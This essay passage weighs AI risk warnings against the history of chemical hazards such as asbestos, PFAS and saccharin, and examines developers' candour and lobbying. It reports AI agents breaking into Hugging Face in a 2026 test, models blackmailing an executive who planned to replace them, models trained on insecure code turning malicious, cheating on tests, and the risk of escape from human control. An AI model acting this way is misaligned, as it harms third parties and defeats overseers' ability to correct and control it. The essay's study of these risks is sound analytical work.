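In AI, the nearest equivalent to illness among factory workers is harm in a test with safeguards switched off, such as the July 2026 exercise in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says such break-ins are far less likely with its normal product settings, much as the asbestos industry said dust controls had made its factories safe. OpenAI may be right, but its claim needs an independent check.

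Toxicologists, however, extrapolate from large doses to small ones, and may exaggerate the danger. The AI systems that people fear most are more capable than any that exist, so researchers have to extrapolate in the opposite direction, from weaker systems to stronger ones, and a good record so far is weak reassurance. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it. A warning about future AI can be right even if no one has been harmed yet, as the warning about ozone was, but chemists could measure the reactions behind the ozone warning in a laboratory.

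Replication proved misleading for saccharin, and in AI it is easy to find but hard to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in invented office scenarios. In one, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models tried blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and models from every company misbehaved in at least some cases. Like a high-dose rat study, the experiment was extreme by design, since it left the models almost no other way to reach their goals. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The 16 results also aren't independent, because companies train their models by similar methods on much the same text.

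Evidence about mechanism looks more promising. Zittrain calls relying on answers that nobody can explain "intellectual debt", and gives aspirin as an earlier example. But researchers can experiment on a model far more freely than on a person. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A team at OpenAI then found a pattern of activity inside such models that they linked to villainous characters. Strengthening the pattern produced malicious answers, and weakening it reduced them. This is good evidence of a mechanism, as similar experiments were for saccharin, but it explains only one laboratory effect and doesn't show how often that effect would matter in ordinary use.

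The closest AI equivalent of a persistent chemical is a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers needed to run it. The developer can't recall the copies, and they don't decay. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is more like a short-lived chemical, because exposure ends when the developer switches it off. GPT-2, whose weights are public, shows that persistence alone doesn't make a model harmful, and the same is true of chemicals.

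Mazur's best clue was who had issued a warning, but in AI it is hard to separate scientists at research institutions from industry. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for, or taken money from, a big technology company. They also found that an article calling for "evidence-based AI policy" did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors.

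Of the chemical record's lessons, the one about private knowledge applies best to AI, since developers see most test results first. Some of what they know has come out much faster than the chemical companies' files did. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, whereas many of DuPont's papers stayed private for decades. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has also demanded information about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. But METR could examine the attack only because OpenAI gave it access, and outsiders can't tell what other companies have kept private.

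### The case against the comparison

Critics reply that precautions designed for other hazards don't suit AI. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the conservative American think tank AEI, objects to laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by expected risk. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that nobody can manage risks this way when the possible outcomes are unknown. She thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that rules for particular uses would work better than general ones. AEI adds that rules borrowed from other hazards may delay the benefits of AI while giving the public a false sense of security.

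Howell is right that no test can rule out a harm nobody has thought of, and rules for particular uses suit problems such as biased hiring. But those rules would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a developer's own test rather than in a customer's use of a product. Unknown outcomes are also a reason to prefer reversible steps, which may mean releasing a model in stages.

AI also has no stable measure of dose. A microgram of PFOS is the same today as it was in 1978, so a toxicologist can repeat an old experiment. In AI, "dose" might mean hours of use, the number of agents or the ability of the model, which don't necessarily rise together. According to the PFAS essay, new models keep appearing, and minor changes can make one much more or less safe. A verdict on a model may therefore be out of date within months, while studies of asbestos workers took decades. The essay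 also notes that, unlike limits on industrial chemicals, limits on systems that produce text and images raise questions of free expression.

The benefits may be far larger too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, the world would lose much more by giving up AI than by giving up a weedkiller. Suppose a ban on advanced AI would cost $10 trillion and prevent a possible harm of $20 trillion. The ban would be worthwhile only if the warning had more than a 50% chance of being right. For a short delay that cost $100 billion and prevented a tenth of that harm, the threshold would be only 5%. Large benefits are therefore a much stronger argument against a ban than against a short delay.

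The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and concluded that learning why an old policy would fail for AI is itself valuable. For example, an asbestos ban can name the fibre because the fibre never changes, but a law that named a particular AI model would soon be obsolete.

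### When developers issue the warnings

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to increase AI's capabilities more slowly. He argued that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Companies might issue such warnings because they believe them, because danger makes good publicity, or because regulation would hold back their rivals.

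*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI companies' warnings are sincere. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Some employees have given up valuable shares to speak out. This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the warning to make money, but much weaker evidence that the warning is right, because a company can be sincere and mistaken. Alexander goes too far in calling the commercial explanations "clearly false", since people can believe a warning and also profit from it.

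In Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack "primarily a public-relations story", meant to show investors how powerful its technology is. Chemical companies had no such motive, because PFOA's toxicity didn't help sell Teflon pans, whereas customers pay for some of the abilities that make AI dangerous. AI companies' general warnings about powerful AI are therefore weaker evidence than a similar admission from DuPont would have been. Publicity explains embarrassing details less well, because no customer wants an agent that attacks strangers. But OpenAI had less to lose by admitting to the break-in once Hugging Face had made it public.

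US vice-president JD Vance suspects that AI companies want regulation for their own advantage, and called their requests "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* describes the fear that new rules would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Amodei wrote that coordination would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

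Actions that require sacrifice are a better test of a company's candour than essays. In mid-September, TechRadar reported that no company backing the plan had named a model it would delay. Anthropic has since moved the start of training for its next main model from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also moved more than 100 people from improving its models to safety work, and now waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next. These steps support the case for candour, but Anthropic reported them itself, and a six-week delay may be a small sacrifice for a leading company. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing and so pushes others to race.

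*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful model to build its successor. Both rules would apply to Anthropic and its rivals. Critics quoted in the article, including a congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, consider the plan too weak.

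Readers can also check the companies' statements against their lobbying. The table combines figures from Infobae with topics from Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

| Company | US federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | Topics included | Public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy | Signed a letter against rules that would "drive innovation overseas" |
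| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Export controls, child safety, electricity costs | Wants binding laws and a slower pace |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity tests, safety oversight, permission for rivals to share information | Agrees that the pace should slow |

Each of the three sums was a record for the company that spent it. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, and it spent at least $50,000 in the same quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). But as Exame points out, the filings don't show whether a company supported or opposed a measure.

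Other evidence is mixed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the lobbying has been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports that AI companies, which it doesn't name, tried and failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI. According to TheZvi, Amodei opposes a broad federal override of other rules, a position consistent with Amodei's essays. OpenAI's position is less clear, because in March 2025 it offered to work with the government in return for lighter regulation.

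These warnings are older than the companies, so honest concern is probably the best explanation for why they began. Commercial advantage may still affect which remedies the companies propose and when.

### Has anyone acted decades ahead of a new risk?

Even a sincere and correct warning is useful only if people can act on it in time. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by a group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which someone had tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead. A case qualified fully only if scientists were not widely concerned at the time, the person had no experience of similar problems to draw on, and there was no feedback on whether the efforts were working. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and found no clear example, though six seemed worth a closer look.

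The benchmark was the physicist Leó Szilárd, who scored 7.24. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and by 1936 had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*. But Hatz cites a study that found his efforts to reduce nuclear danger had "limited or ambiguous" results at best.

The highest-scoring new candidate, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that misuse of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. AI Impacts dates the first documented resistance to more than 20 years later. That may be true of some bacteria, but by 1942 American doctors had reported resistant staphylococci in patients treated with penicillin, so Fleming was partly describing an existing problem. Clair Patterson's campaign against lead scored only 3.74 because it, too, addressed a problem that already existed.

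The survey did not include the ozone layer, probably the closest chemical case, although scientists could keep checking that warning against new measurements. Most of the surveyed cases also offered more feedback than expected. For example, people preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes.

Half an hour per case is too little to show that long-range action fails, and there may be few examples only because few people have tried it. AI Impacts suggests two readings of its results. Either feedback is usually available, and should be for AI too, or AI is an unusual risk that people must handle correctly the first time. The incidents of 2026 support the first reading for hacking and for cheating on tests, because developers can study each failure and change the next system. They are much less useful for judging the risk that a system permanently escapes human control,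 since nobody could then use what they had learned.
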